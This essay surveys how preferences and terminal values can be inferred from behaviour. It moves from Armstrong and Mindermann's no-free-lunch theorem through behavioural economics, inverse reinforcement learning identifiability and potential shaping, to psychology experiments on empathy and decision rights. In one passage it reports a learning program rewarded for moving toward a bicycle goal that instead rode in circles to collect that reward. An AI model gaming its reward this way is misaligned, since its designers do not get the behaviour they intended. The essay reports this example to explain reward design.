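Armstrong and Mindermann's first theorem is that for any policy *π* and any reward function *R*, there is a planner *p* such that *p*(*R*) = *π*. To prove this, let *p* be the planner that produces *π* from every reward function. So if we assume nothing about Ann's planner, her behaviour doesn't rule out any account of what she wants. They call this a "no free lunch" result, after similar theorems in machine learning, which show that no learning method works well without assumptions.

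Someone who tries to help Ann may therefore do badly. Armstrong and Mindermann measure this by regret, which is the best reward the helper could have obtained for her minus the reward he obtains. Suppose he presses one of two buttons each day. If he always presses the left one, and Ann values it at −1 and the right one at 1, his regret is 2 a day, the largest possible. If he alternated, his regret would still average 1 a day. Using a 2017 theorem by Everitt and colleagues, Armstrong and Mindermann show that whatever the helper does, there is some reward function for which his regret is at least half the maximum.

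### Does simplicity help?

Scientists often face several theories that fit the same data, and they usually prefer the simplest, a principle known as Occam's razor. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that it doesn't solve this problem. They measure the complexity of a pair, *K*(*p*, *R*), by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. The proof has three steps:

1. Take the shortest program that produces any compatible pair. If we add an instruction to apply the planner to the reward function, the program produces the policy. So the policy is at most slightly more complex than the simplest compatible pair.
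2. Take a program for the policy. If we add "do this whatever the rewards are" and set every reward to 0, we get the pair in which Ann wants nothing. If we instead add "give 1 to the action this policy takes and 0 to the others" and a planner that takes the highest reward, we get the pair in which she wants to do whatever she does.
3. Each degenerate pair is therefore at most a few instructions longer than the simplest compatible pair.

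If the instructions added in the first step have length *a* and those added in the second have length *b*, then for every compatible pair,

*K*(degenerate pair) ≤ *K*(*π*) + *b* ≤ *K*(*p*, *R*) + *a* + *b*

A similar argument applies to the Ann who dislikes Ben. For any planner *p*, we can define a reversed planner −*p* that first changes the sign of every reward and then does what *p* would do. If we also reverse the reward function, the two sign changes cancel, so (−*p*, −*R*) produces the same policy as (*p*, *R*). The programs for the two pairs differ by only a few instructions.

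These results depend on the programming language. In a contrived language, the true pair might be a single character and every other pair very long. Armstrong and Mindermann assume a reasonable language, in which operations such as changing a sign are short. They also consider other measures of simplicity. Counting a program's running time doesn't remove the problem, because the planner that ignores rewards runs as fast as the policy. Requiring the planner and the reward function to be about equally complex would exclude the degenerate pairs above but still allow a mixture that uses one of them in some situations and the other in the rest.

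The argument so far shows only that the degenerate pairs are nearly as simple as any other. Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture that the true pair is considerably more complex, because a reasonable account of what someone wants has to specify which actions are mistakes and how serious they are. They cite an experiment in which the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods. The effect seemed to be stronger for chocolate than for wine, and an account of what these people wanted would have to include such details. The degenerate pairs leave them out, as in the case where Ann wants to do whatever she does and so never makes a mistake.

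### A reply on behalf of simplicity

The conjecture is the weakest part of the argument. A reviewer for NIPS 2018, the machine-learning conference that accepted the paper, called an earlier version of the conjecture a strong assumption that needed more support, but later found Armstrong and Mindermann's explanation convincing.

The true pair can be complex and still be the shortest way to produce Ann's behaviour. If her brain works out what to do from what she wants, the shortest program for her behaviour might contain her real reward function and her real planner, and apply the planner to the reward function. Each degenerate pair has to contain a program for her behaviour, so it would consist of the true pair plus a few extra instructions. A search that began with the shortest programs would find the true pair first.

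The extra instructions might also matter more than they seem to. On one standard way of weighing theories by simplicity, each extra bit of program halves a theory's probability, so ten extra bits make it about 1,000 times less likely. A similar problem arises in physics, where we could replace the usual laws and starting conditions with a single "law" that lists everything that ever happens. This law can be written almost as briefly as the simplest theory, because a program can use that theory to generate the list. Yet few people conclude that simplicity is useless in physics.

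However, if Ann's wants and biases were part of the shortest program for her behaviour, we might expect a simple way to work them out from what she does. People have tried to find one for centuries without success, which is some evidence for the conjecture but not a proof.

The reply is less effective against the hypothesis that Ann dislikes Ben. On that hypothesis, her planner picks the option with the lowest reward instead of the highest, and her reward function is her own effort minus Ben's relief instead of Ben's relief minus her own effort. Neither description is clearly longer, so simplicity gives us little reason to think that she likes him.

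Armstrong's *Strong implication of preference uncertainty* explains why this matters more for preferences than for physics. He imagines a theory in which tiny invisible angels push every particle exactly as general relativity predicts. No evidence could change the relative probability of the two theories, but anyone who only wants predictions can use either. Someone who wants to help Ann can't use her four pairs interchangeably. The helper should carry Ben's shopping when she is away if she likes him, but leave him to struggle if she dislikes him.

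One commenter gave the example of a person who drinks coffee every morning. They may want the coffee, or they may prefer not to drink it but be unable to wake up without it, in which case a helper should encourage them to cut down. By the same reasoning, someone who has never tried heroin might want it and be making a mistake by staying away.

### Alice and Bob's poker game

One way to find out what someone wants is to look at how they make decisions. In an example from Armstrong and Mindermann, Alice is playing poker against Bob, and her hand loses only if he holds one particular pair of cards. Bob has been betting confidently. Alice could fold, but she calls, which means she matches his bet and they compare hands.

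Alice may call because she wants to win money and has worked out from the cards that Bob's hand is probably weaker. Or she may call because she is attracted to him, wants to flatter him by letting him win, and has judged from his confidence that his hand is stronger. Her reward functions in the two cases are exact opposites. If we could examine her reasoning, we could see whether she estimated her chances from the cards or from Bob's manner, and whether she calls when she expects to win or when she expects to lose. We would still have to establish which parts of her brain represent the cards and which represent Bob.

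We could also watch her play when she knows what Bob is holding. If she calls only with the better hand, she seems to want the money. But this assumes that she doesn't make mistakes when the facts are plain. Armstrong and Mindermann call such assumptions normative, and say that we can't learn them from observation alone. They argue that people must share many of these assumptions, because people often agree about who is behaving irrationally.

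### How economists look for mistakes

Economists also need assumptions of this kind to study mistakes. Kőszegi and Rabin (2008), in *Revealed Mistakes and Revealed Preferences*, propose a method with three steps:

1. Find a situation in which it is safe to assume something about what the person wants, such as that she prefers more money to less, so that her bets reveal her beliefs.
2. Compare her beliefs with the true probabilities.
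3. If they differ, look for a general theory of her mistakes and preferences that also explains what she does elsewhere.

Kőszegi and Rabin's *Mistakes in Choice-Based Welfare Analysis* gives the example of a woman who bets on a fair coin. After seeing three heads in a row, she chooses a bet that pays $85 for heads and $120 for tails over one that pays $120 for heads and $90 for tails. Her bet is worth $102.50 on average, and the other is worth $105. After three tails, she similarly accepts a lower average payoff to bet on heads. If she hasn't seen any flips, she takes the bet with the higher average payoff. She seems to believe in the gambler's fallacy, the idea that tails is "due" after a run of heads.

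Once we know this, we can learn about her other preferences. Suppose that after three heads, she prefers a bet that pays 4 apples on heads and 4 oranges on tails to one that pays 5 oranges on heads and 5 apples on tails. She gives up a piece of fruit to get oranges on tails, which she thinks is more likely, so she must like oranges more. An observer who assumed that she understood coins would find this choice hard to explain.

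We could instead say that she enjoys betting that the coin will change sides. Kőszegi and Rabin accept that such a theory can match any behaviour. They prefer the gambler's fallacy as an explanation because it predicts what she will do in new situations, whereas a taste for changes would not help us infer whether she prefers apples or oranges.

Sometimes it is clear that a person has made a mistake, but not which one. Kőszegi and Rabin describe a pregnant woman who plans to give birth without an anaesthetic and predicts that she will. During labour, she asks for one. She may have underestimated the pain, in which case her later choice is the better guide to her interests, or she may have lacked the self-control to carry out her plan, in which case her earlier choice is. To tell which mistake she made, an observer would need other situations in which the two explanations imply different behaviour.

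Even choices without mistakes may not show what makes someone happy. Suppose a person shares with others whenever she can. She may enjoy sharing, or she may share only to avoid feeling guilty and wish that nobody had given her the opportunity. Kőszegi and Rabin point out that she makes the same choice either way. Offering her a way to avoid the opportunity may not reveal her reason, since she might feel guilty about avoiding it.

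### Evidence from savings and credit cards

Beshears, Choi and colleagues (2008), in *How are Preferences Revealed?*, distinguish the preferences that would explain a person's choices from those that represent the person's real interests. They expect the two to differ most when people:

- accept a default instead of actively choosing
- face a complicated decision
- have little experience of it
- are the targets of marketing
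- have to weigh the present against the future

The evidence on defaults comes from four companies that changed how employees joined a retirement savings plan. When employees had to sign up, between 25% and 43% had joined six months after being hired. When the companies enrolled them automatically and let them opt out, between 86% and 96% were members. The form is unlikely to have changed how much people wanted to save for old age. When another company required new employees to say whether they wanted to join, the proportion that joined was between the rates for the two defaults, slightly closer to that for automatic enrolment.

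Beshears and colleagues also recommend giving more weight to experienced people's choices. New credit card holders pay four times as much in fees as people who have held a card for years. Each time they pay a fee, such as a late fee, they become a third less likely to pay it again the next month. This suggests that the earlier fees were mistakes, since people who were happy to pay for the convenience of being late would have no reason to stop.

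These studies detect mistakes when people's choices change with an irrelevant detail or with practice. Rubinstein and Salant's man makes the same choices under any default and never learns, so neither method would detect his mistake. But Beshears and colleagues also give some weight to what people say they want, and he might tell us he would love a cup of tea.

Preferences are hard to infer from choices about the future, even when we know exactly how someone makes them. Beshears and colleagues consider a person who gives every future cost and benefit half the weight of a present one. An investment costs her 4 and brings her 6 one period later. When she considers it in advance, the cost and the benefit are both in the future, so it is worth −2 + 3 = 1, and she plans to invest. When the moment arrives, it is worth −4 + 3 = −1, and she doesn't invest, so her plan and her action reveal opposite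 preferences.

*Beyond Revealed Preference* (Bernheim and Rangel, 2008) defines a person's welfare by their choices, without deciding which of their conflicting preferences is real. Roughly, option A is better than option B if the person never chooses B when A is available. If the choice changes with the default or with when the person decides, the method doesn't rank the options. Analysts may leave out situations that confuse or manipulate people, but some cases remain disputed. Some people might say that we see our interests most clearly from a distance, and others that we appreciate a reward properly only when it is in front of us. Bernheim and Rangel say that patterns of choice can't settle this disagreement.

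Their method implies that water is better than tea for the man who minimises his happiness, because he never chooses tea when water is available. This follows from defining welfare by choice, but it doesn't tell us what he wants.

### Is mental illness a preference or a constraint?

The economist Bryan Caplan and the psychiatrist Scott Alexander have long argued about a real case of this problem. Economists explain what people buy by their preferences and constraints, such as their budget. In *The Economics of Szasz*, Caplan (2006) builds on the work of the psychiatrist Thomas Szasz to argue that physical illnesses are constraints, as when flu lowers a person's best physical performance, but most mental illnesses are unusual preferences. In his view, an alcoholic has an exceptionally strong preference for alcohol, and someone with attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD) strongly dislikes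 work and loves variety. In Armstrong and Mindermann's terms, Caplan assumes a competent planner and changes the reward function.

Caplan points out that when American psychiatrists voted in 1973 to stop classifying homosexuality as an illness, their moral judgement had changed, but no new test had disproved the old view. He also doesn't think brain science can settle what counts as an illness. If nuns turned out to have unusual brain chemistry, we wouldn't conclude that being a nun was an illness. Alexander agrees that neurobiology alone can't prove Caplan wrong.

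In *Contra Caplan on Mental Illness*, Alexander compares a woman who has depression and ADHD with an executive who has the flu. Both miss work, can't concentrate and spend their free time in bed, and both would like to be more active. Caplan would still say she has unusual preferences while he faces a constraint. Alexander also considers somebody who goes to work after an hour's sleep. We could say he lacks energy, or that he now values a nap more than doing a good job. Either way, we would think he needed more sleep, not that he was getting what he wanted. Alexander concludes that the distinction between preferences and constraints breaks down in such cases.

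Caplan proposes drawing the line with what he calls the "gun to the head test". As Econlib explains it, a diabetic ordered at gunpoint to normalise his insulin levels without medical help couldn't do it, but a person with an overeating disorder facing the same threat could put down the doughnut. Caplan infers that overeaters can behave differently and eat because they prefer to.

The test shows that the overeater can stop, but it doesn't show that she wants to eat, because the threat changes her incentives as well as revealing her abilities. For example, the figures from the investment could also describe a drinker. Staying sober today is worth −4 to him now and 6 later, and he gives the future half weight. He therefore values sobriety at −1, so he drinks. If somebody threatens him with an immediate punishment worth −2 for drinking, he stays sober. He passes the test, even though he would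 have planned to stay sober if asked a week earlier.

Applied carelessly, the test would also classify flu as a preference, since the executive could probably get out of bed at gunpoint. Caplan can reply that no threat would make the executive run as fast as usual. To compare depression with flu fairly, we would have to ask whether a large enough incentive could restore a depressed person's best performance, not just get her out of bed.

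People's responses to incentives are even less informative about their beliefs. Caplan notes that some psychiatric patients deny their delusions to avoid electroconvulsive therapy. Alexander replies that he firmly believes Greenland is in the northern hemisphere, but would say it was as far south as anyone liked if threatened with the same treatment.

Alexander's strongest example is an alcoholic who stops drinking and attends Alcoholics Anonymous three times a week for three years. After a very bad day he gets drunk, and he is so ashamed that he attempts suicide. When he recovers, he goes back to the meetings. It would be strange to say that he prefers this whole sequence. Caplan suggests that alcoholics express regret because it helps them avoid social and legal penalties, but three years of meetings and a suicide attempt seem far too much to go through for one night's drinking. Alexander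 objects that the same kind of reasoning could show that Caplan, a libertarian, is secretly a Republican who has written hundreds of essays as a cover.

Kőszegi and Rabin suggest a better test than a threat. In one of their examples, a woman bets that she will exercise and then always watches television. If she could decide in advance to make exercise her only option, she would. An observer could similarly offer an alcoholic, in private, the chance to make alcohol unavailable to himself next week. Someone who values drink above everything else would refuse, and because the offer is private, he would have no reason to pretend. If the alcoholic accepted, we would know that his plans conflict with what he does when alcohol is available. But as Bernheim and Rangel argue, we would need more than his choices to decide which of the two to respect.

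## How can a terminal value be told from an instrumental one?

The man whose sister has pneumonia wants penicillin only as a means to her recovery, while a coin collector wants old coins for their own sake. We can tell the two kinds of wanting apart by changing what the penicillin and the coins lead to. If a doctor explains that the sister has a virus that penicillin can't cure, her brother will stop looking for the drug. If the government withdraws the coins so that they can no longer be spent, the collector will keep collecting them.

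### Cutting the link

To test whether an agent wants M for its own sake or only because M leads to E, an observer can break the link between M and E, make sure the agent knows, and watch whether it still pursues M. If the agent stops, it wanted M only as a means to E, and if it continues, it seems to want M for its own sake. The observer can also give the agent E unconditionally and check whether it still pursues M.

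Some things have both instrumental and terminal value. A person might pay up to 10 pounds for an old coin while shops accept it as payment for 6 pounds' worth of goods, but only up to 4 pounds once shops stop accepting it. If the two kinds of value add together, 6 of the 10 pounds were instrumental value and 4 were terminal.

The test can give the wrong answer if M also leads to something the observer hasn't thought of. For example, someone who keeps buying coins withdrawn from circulation may plan to sell them to collectors. The test can also fail if the agent doesn't believe the link is broken, or pursues M out of habit, which is one of the mistakes that can look like a preference.

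### The key and the room

An observer who can't interfere may not learn the same thing even by watching for a long time, as a small example shows. An agent stands outside a locked room. It can take a key or leave with nothing. If it takes the key, it can open the door, or drop the key and leave with nothing. If it opens the door, it spends one step in the room and the episode ends. The agent's discount factor is 0.9, meaning it values a reward one step later at 0.9 times its present value.

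Here are two reward functions it might have:

| | Wants the room | Seems to love keys |
|---|---|---|
| Taking the key | 0 | 8.1 |
| Wandering off | 0 | 0 |
| Opening the door | 0 | 0 |
| Dropping the key | 0 | −9 |
| Being in the room | 10 | 0 |

Once the first agent has the key, opening the door is worth 0.9 × 10 = 9 and dropping the key is worth 0. At the start, therefore, taking the key is worth 0.9 × 9 = 8.1 and wandering off is worth 0. The second agent gets 8.1 as soon as it takes the key. It then opens the door, which is worth 0, because dropping the key is worth −9.

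Both agents take the key and open the door, and they prefer these choices by the same margins, 8.1 at the start and 9 at the door. So if someone offers at the start to pay them to wander off, both accept any payment above 8.1. If they sometimes choose the worse option by accident, and do so less often when the margin is larger, they will make mistakes equally often. Yet the first agent values the key only as a means, and the second doesn't care about the room at all.

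### Potential shaping

We can turn the first reward function into the second by a simple recipe. Give every situation a number, called its potential and written Φ. In this case, holding the key has a potential of 9, being in the room has a potential of 10, and everything else has 0. Then, whenever the agent moves from situation *s* to situation *s*′, add γΦ(*s*′) − Φ(*s*) to its reward, where γ is the discount factor:

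- Taking the key: 0 + 0.9 × 9 − 0 = 8.1
- Opening the door: 0 + 0.9 × 10 − 9 = 0
- Dropping the key: 0 + 0.9 × 0 − 9 = −9
- Being in the room, after which the episode ends: 10 + 0.9 × 0 − 10 = 0

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, proved that this recipe, now called potential shaping, never changes which policies are best, whatever potentials we choose. To see why, add up the extra rewards along any path from *s*₀ to *s*₁ to *s*₂ and so on, discounting as we go:

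[γΦ(*s*₁) − Φ(*s*₀)] + γ[γΦ(*s*₂) − Φ(*s*₁)] + γ²[γΦ(*s*₃) − Φ(*s*₂)] + …

Each potential except the first appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so these cancel and leave −Φ(*s*₀), which depends only on where the agent starts. Every policy gains or loses the same amount, so the best policy is still the best. Ng, Harada and Russell also showed that, apart from multiplying all the rewards by a positive number, potential shaping is the only change guaranteed to preserve the best policy when we know nothing more about the environment.

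Klassen (2016) notes in lecture slides on the paper that if each potential equals the reward the agent expects from that situation onward, no situation has any future value left. We used those potentials for holding the key and being in the room, so the second agent receives the whole value of the room when it takes the key, before it enters the room.

The 1999 paper was about how to reward a learning program for making progress without changing what it learns to do. Klassen quotes Randløv and Alstrøm, who were teaching a program to ride a simulated bicycle to a goal. They rewarded it for riding towards the goal but didn't penalise it for riding away, so it rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around its starting point. They had meant progress to be a means of reaching the goal, but their reward made progress worth pursuing even if the program never arrived. Potential shaping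 prevents this by taking back the reward the program gained by moving closer whenever it moves away again.

### Welding the door shut

Suppose the door is now welded shut and both agents are told. Trying the door then fails and ends the episode. Suppose also that picking up the key takes an effort worth 1, so that any difference between the agents shows in what they do. When the door worked, both agents would still have taken the key, since 8.1 − 1 is 7.1. The first agent now has no use for the key and would lose 1 by taking it, so it wanders off.

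The second agent's choice depends on what its rewards attach to, which we haven't settled. If they attach to situations and actions, trying the door with the key in hand is worth 0 whether or not the door opens. Taking the key is then still worth 7.1, so the agent takes it, and the test seems to have detected a terminal value.

But rewards can also attach to whole transitions, meaning a situation, an action and the situation that follows. Trying the door and getting in then has a separate reward from trying the door and failing. For the failure, the recipe gives 0 + 0.9 × 0 − 9 = −9, because the second agent loses its advance if it doesn't reach the room. Taking the key is now worth 8.1 − 1 + 0.9 × (−9) = −1, so this agent also wanders off.

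| Value of taking the key | Door works | Door welded, rewards on situations and actions | Door welded, rewards on transitions |
|---|---|---|---|
| First agent | 7.1 | −1 | −1 |
| Second agent | 7.1 | 7.1 | −1 |

Watching the agents while the door worked could not have revealed the reward for failing to open it, because no agent failed. It might have been −9, 0 or anything else. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2023) proves a general version of this point. If a new environment changes the probabilities of what some actions lead to, then for any values we choose, there is a reward function that fits all the behaviour in the old environment and gives those actions exactly those expected values in the new one. The result requires that rewards can depend on where an action leads. If they can't, the reward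 function can no longer be varied in this way, although some potential shaping is usually still possible.

An observer therefore has to decide what kinds of thing the agent can value before interpreting the test. An agent that takes the useless key may love keys, or it may enjoy rattling a door that won't open. An agent that leaves the key may want only the room, or it may love keys but hate failing at doors even more. The test result is clear if we assume that the pleasure of holding a key doesn't depend on what happens at the door. That assumption is reasonable for most coin collectors, but it comes from what we already believe about them, and we can't infer it from their choices.

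### Varying the environment

Inverse reinforcement learning is the study of how to infer an agent's reward function from its behaviour. Once researchers specify what the rewards attach to, they can work out how much they need to vary the environment to infer the function.

Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, described every reward function that makes an observed policy optimal in a single environment. As Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, point out, Ng and Russell assumed that rewards depend only on the situation the agent is in. Write the rewards as a list *R*, with one number for each situation. Let *P*π be the table of probabilities of moving from each situation to each other one when the agent follows its policy, and *P*ₐ the same table when it takes action *a*. The rewards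 fit the policy exactly when, for every action *a*,

(*P*π − *P*ₐ)(*I* − γ*P*π)⁻¹*R* ≥ 0

where *I* is the identity matrix. The part (*I* − γ*P*π)⁻¹*R* gives the total discounted reward the agent can expect from each situation if it sticks to its policy. The inequality says that no single departure from the policy would lead anywhere better.

A list of zeros always satisfies this condition, because every policy then ties for best. Ng and Russell proposed choosing, from all the lists that fit, one that makes the alternatives look as bad as possible while giving most situations a reward of zero. Preferring zeros would lead us to choose the first reward function in our example, which has only one nonzero number. That choice would be wrong for an agent that really did love keys. *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning* (2025) deals with rewards that can change over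 time, and narrows down the candidates by assuming that the rewards rarely change.

Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, preferred to change the environment. They separated the ambiguity that experiments can remove from the ambiguity they can't. As with utility functions, experiments can't reveal the zero and unit of the rewards, and don't need to. They also can't rule out that the agent wants nothing. Experiments can remove all the other ambiguity about the rewards.

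In one of their examples, an agent in a maze always takes the shortest route to square *x*. It may care only about *x*, or it may also like square *y* and pass through it when two routes to *x* are equally short. Its visits to *y* could therefore be just part of the journey to *x*, but when the experimenter moves the walls, the agent's new route shows that *y* does attract it. In a third maze, the agent goes to *y* when *y* is 4 steps away and *x* is 11. If its discount factor is 0.9, *y* must be worth at least 0.9⁷, or about 48%, as much as *x*.

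How many such experiments does the observer need? Amin and Singh first consider an experimenter who can make any action lead anywhere, and give a procedure with two stages:

1. Find the agent's favourite situation and its least favourite by offering choices between pairs of situations. One experiment can test many pairs at once and rule out half the candidates.
2. In each remaining situation, let the agent choose between staying there and a gamble between the best and worst situations. Adjust the odds until the agent is almost indifferent.

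The second stage is von Neumann and Morgenstern's way of measuring utility, applied to situations instead of holidays. With 100 situations, the first stage takes about seven rounds to find the best and seven to find the worst. Ten rounds of the second stage then determine every reward to within a thousandth of the gap between best and worst.

Amin and Singh also simulated an experimenter who can only build walls. The agents lived in a grid of 100 squares, with one worth 10, five worth 1 and the rest worth nothing. When they analysed behaviour in a single maze, even their best combination of maze and method misjudged some square's reward by more than 5 on average. With an error that large, a method could hardly tell the squares worth 1 from those worth nothing.

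### How much two environments can settle

It is easier to infer rewards from an agent that doesn't always choose its best action. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, studied agents that choose partly at random but take better actions more often. The frequencies show how much better one action is than another, and a parameter λ sets how random the choices are. Cao and colleagues assume that rewards depend on situations and actions. They prove that if we choose any number *v*(*s*) for each situation *s*, there is exactly one reward function that produces the observed behaviour and makes *v*(*s*) the total value of being in that situation:

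*f*(*s*, *a*) = λ log π(*a*|*s*) + *v*(*s*) − γ × (the expected value of *v* in the next situation)

Here π(*a*|*s*) is how often the agent takes action *a* in situation *s*. The behaviour does not constrain *v*, so we can freely choose one number for each situation.

In the original house, for example, we can set λ to 1 and try several choices of *v*. All of these columns fit the same frequencies to two decimal places:

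| | Wants the room | Seems to love keys | Hates giving up |
|---|---|---|---|
| *v* at the start | 8.1 | 8.1 | 0 |
| *v* when holding the key | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| *v* in the room | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Reward for taking the key | 0 | 8.1 | 0 |
| Reward for wandering off | 0 | 0 | −8.1 |
| Reward for opening the door | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Reward for dropping the key | 0 | −9 | −9 |
| Reward for being in the room | 10 | 0 | 0 |

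In the last column, the agent never looks ahead and values every action for the action's own sake. Cao and colleagues note that many methods in the field implicitly assume an agent like this. A researcher using one of these methods would find no instrumental values, because the method assumes there are none.

Rawat and Rust (2026) explain in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that economists often choose between such columns by assuming they know the reward for one action in each situation. If we assume that wandering off, dropping the key and being in the room are all worth 0, we calculate a reward of 9 for opening the door. The agent then appears to value opening the door for its own sake. Rawat and Rust warn that if such an assumption is wrong, the model can fit past behaviour perfectly and still make wrong predictions. Some predictions are safe, though. In the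 original house, every column in the table implies that the agent would need the same amount of extra reward to wander off.

Cao and colleagues prove that if we observe agents with the same rewards in two sufficiently different environments, or with two sufficiently different discount factors, we can usually recover those rewards exactly, apart from a constant added to all of them. A lower discount factor reduces the value of a means to a future end, but not the value of something the agent enjoys at once. Suppose we find agents like our first two but with a discount factor of 0.5. For the one that wants the room, taking the key is now worth 0.5 × 0.5 × 10 = 2.5. For the one that loves the key, it is still worth 8.1. If we offer them 5 to wander off, the first will usually accept and the second will usually refuse.

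This only works if the two agents have the same rewards. A patient person and an impatient one may also want different things. The two environments must also differ in the right way. Moving the whole house to another street, for example, would teach us nothing. According to *Utilizing Prior Solutions for Reward Shaping and Composition in Entropy-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2022), a pair of environments fails to rule out a false reward function if some potentials explain it in the first environment and some potentials, possibly different ones, explain it in the second.

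More data from a single environment can't make up for this. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) shows that even with infinitely many situations and actions, potential shaping is still possible, as are any changes to rewards for events that never happen. *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (2026) compares two grids built from the same kinds of square in different layouts. Even unlimited feedback in the first grid leaves candidate rewards that fail in the second. Feedback in the second narrows the candidates enough for the reward to work in both, so the observer's choice of environment matters.

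The same limits apply when the agent interacts with another agent. *Learning Rewards in Strategic Games* (2026) is about recovering a player's rewards by watching one fixed pair of strategies. Sometimes the observer can't even find rewards that correctly predict how the player would respond to other strategies.

### Comparing partial histories

Observers can also ask an agent to compare things that it isn't currently choosing between. Skalse and colleagues classified the kinds of evidence researchers use by what each one leaves open in a single environment. The table lists four of them, leaving aside rewards for events that can't happen there:

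| What the observer learns | What still fits |
|---|---|
| The best actions in each situation | Any rewards that make the same actions best |
| How often a partly random agent takes each action | The true rewards after potential shaping, or after moving reward between possible results of the same action |
| The agent's preferences between lotteries over complete histories | The true rewards after scaling, or after shaping with equal potentials at every starting point |
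| How often a partly random agent prefers one partial history to another | Only the true rewards |

A complete history runs from the start to the end of an episode, so it always includes whatever the key leads to. A partial history can stop after the agent picks up the key. If we ask the agent to compare that partial history with one in which it wanders off, we can separate the key from the room without changing the door. An agent that only wants the room will pick each about half the time, while one that values the key for itself will nearly always pick the key.

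The randomness is useful here because the frequencies show how much the agent prefers one history to another. If the agent compared partial histories without mistakes, we would learn only how it ranks them. But the method assumes that the agent judges a partial history by its contents alone. Most people who imagine picking up a key will think about what it opens. They may then prefer the key even if it is only a means, and the observer will mistake it for a terminal value.

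### Batson's experiments on empathy

Psychologists have applied the link-cutting test to kindness. Someone who watches another person suffer is often upset, and helping can end both the suffering and the distress of watching it. The helper may want to relieve the other person for that person's sake, or only as a means to feeling better. An experimenter can find out which by offering the helper an easier way to stop feeling distressed.

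Daniel Batson and colleagues did this in *Is Empathic Emotion a Source of Altruistic Motivation?* (1981). In the first experiment, 44 female students watched a woman called Elaine apparently receive electric shocks and find them very unpleasant. Elaine was acting, and there were no shocks. The experimenter then asked each student whether she would take Elaine's place. Half the students believed that if they refused, they could leave without seeing any more shocks. The others expected to have to watch the rest of the session.

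The researchers also varied how much empathy the students were likely to feel. Some received a questionnaire showing that Elaine's values and interests were like their own, and the others received one showing that they were very different. There were 11 students in each of the four groups. The percentages who offered to take Elaine's place were:

| | Could leave | Had to keep watching |
|---|---|---|
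| Elaine seemed different | 18% | 64% |
| Elaine seemed similar | 91% | 82% |

When Elaine seemed different, most students helped only if they would otherwise have had to watch. Many of them seem to have helped so that they wouldn't have to see her suffer. When Elaine seemed similar, the chance to leave made no such difference, as we would expect if those students wanted her suffering to end for her own sake. The groups were small, but a second experiment, which used a placebo to influence how students interpreted their feelings, gave a similar pattern. When leaving was easy, 83% of those who mainly felt empathy helped, compared with 33% of those who mainly felt distress.

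Critics who think people are ultimately selfish have suggested other ends that helping might serve. The most obvious is avoiding a troubling memory, since students who felt close to Elaine may have expected the memory of her to bother them even after they left the room. In 2009, Stocks, Lishner and Decker tested this by telling participants that a memory exercise would either preserve or erase what they remembered about a person in need. Those who felt empathy were still willing to help when they expected to forget.

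Alternatively, empathy may make people expect to feel guilty if they refuse to help. Batson and colleagues tested this in 1988 by giving participants a good excuse, such as telling them that most other people had declined. Those who felt a lot of empathy still tended to help. The same studies also tested whether people help for the pleasure of having helped. Participants expected a chance to save someone from shocks, and some then learned that the person would no longer receive any. Those who felt empathy were just as pleased when the person escaped without their help. If they had mainly wanted to be the rescuer, they should have been disappointed.

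Robert Cialdini and colleagues proposed in 1987 that empathy makes people sad and that they help to cheer themselves up. They gave some participants a placebo that would supposedly keep their mood from changing for a while, so that helping could not improve it. Feeling empathy no longer made those participants more helpful. Batson and colleagues responded in 1989 with studies in which some participants expected something else to improve their mood soon. Among participants who felt empathy, those who expected this improvement helped just as much as those who did not. If helping were only a means to a better mood, it should have dropped both when participants believed their mood could not improve and when they believed it would soon improve anyway.

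Each of these studies tests one selfish motive, and a critic can always suggest another, but a critic who does so after every result is no longer making a testable claim. The experiments make it unlikely that escape from an unpleasant sight explains most empathic helping, and they weaken the explanations based on guilt and pride. The disagreement about sadness is harder to settle from these results. Cialdini and colleagues later raised a different objection, that people who feel empathy may see part of themselves in the other person. If they are right, it isn't clear that helping the other person and helping oneself are separate ends, so experiments may be unable to separate them.

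### Paying to stay in charge

Many people like to make their own decisions, perhaps because they expect better results or because they value being in charge for its own sake. Bartling, Fehr and Herz (2014), in *The Intrinsic Value of Decision Rights*, designed an experiment to separate these reasons.

One participant, the principal, could choose a project and how much effort to put into it, or hand both choices to another participant, the agent. More effort cost more but made the project more likely to succeed. The principal stated the minimum effort she would require from the agent to hand over control. At that minimum, she should have been indifferent between deciding herself and letting the agent decide.

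Either way, the result was a lottery with known chances of success and known payoffs for both people. In a second part of the experiment, the researchers showed the principal these lotteries with nothing for anyone to decide, and asked what guaranteed amount of money she considered equal to each. If she valued control only as a means to good payoffs, the two lotteries should have been worth the same to her.

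On average, principals would give up control only for a lottery worth at least about 17% more than the one they could get by staying in charge. Most valued control beyond what it earned them. Attitudes to risk can't easily explain this, because the principals judged both lotteries in the same way and those judgements already reflected their attitudes to risk.

The experiment shows that being in charge was worth money to the principals, but it doesn't show why. They may have enjoyed making decisions, disliked depending on another person, or wanted to be responsible for their own results. A further experiment could separate the first two motives by letting a computer make the decision instead of a person. Principals who only dislike depending on another person would ask for less compensation than before, while those who enjoy deciding would ask for just as much.

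### Giving when taking is possible

In a dictator game, one participant decides how to divide money with another, who has no say. Many people give something away, as Andreoni and Miller's participants did. They may give because they want the other person to have more money, or as a means of appearing decent to the experimenter or to themselves.

An experimenter can test this by changing what a gift shows about the giver while keeping its payoffs the same. List (2007), in *On the Interpretation of Giving in Dictator Games*, gave both participants $5 and gave the dictator another $5 to divide. In one version the dictator could only give, while in the others the dictator could also take some of the other person's $5.

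| What the dictator could do | Dictators who gave something |
|---|---|
| Give up to $5 | 71% |
| Give up to $5 or take $1 | 35% |
| Give up to $5 or take up to $5 | 10% |

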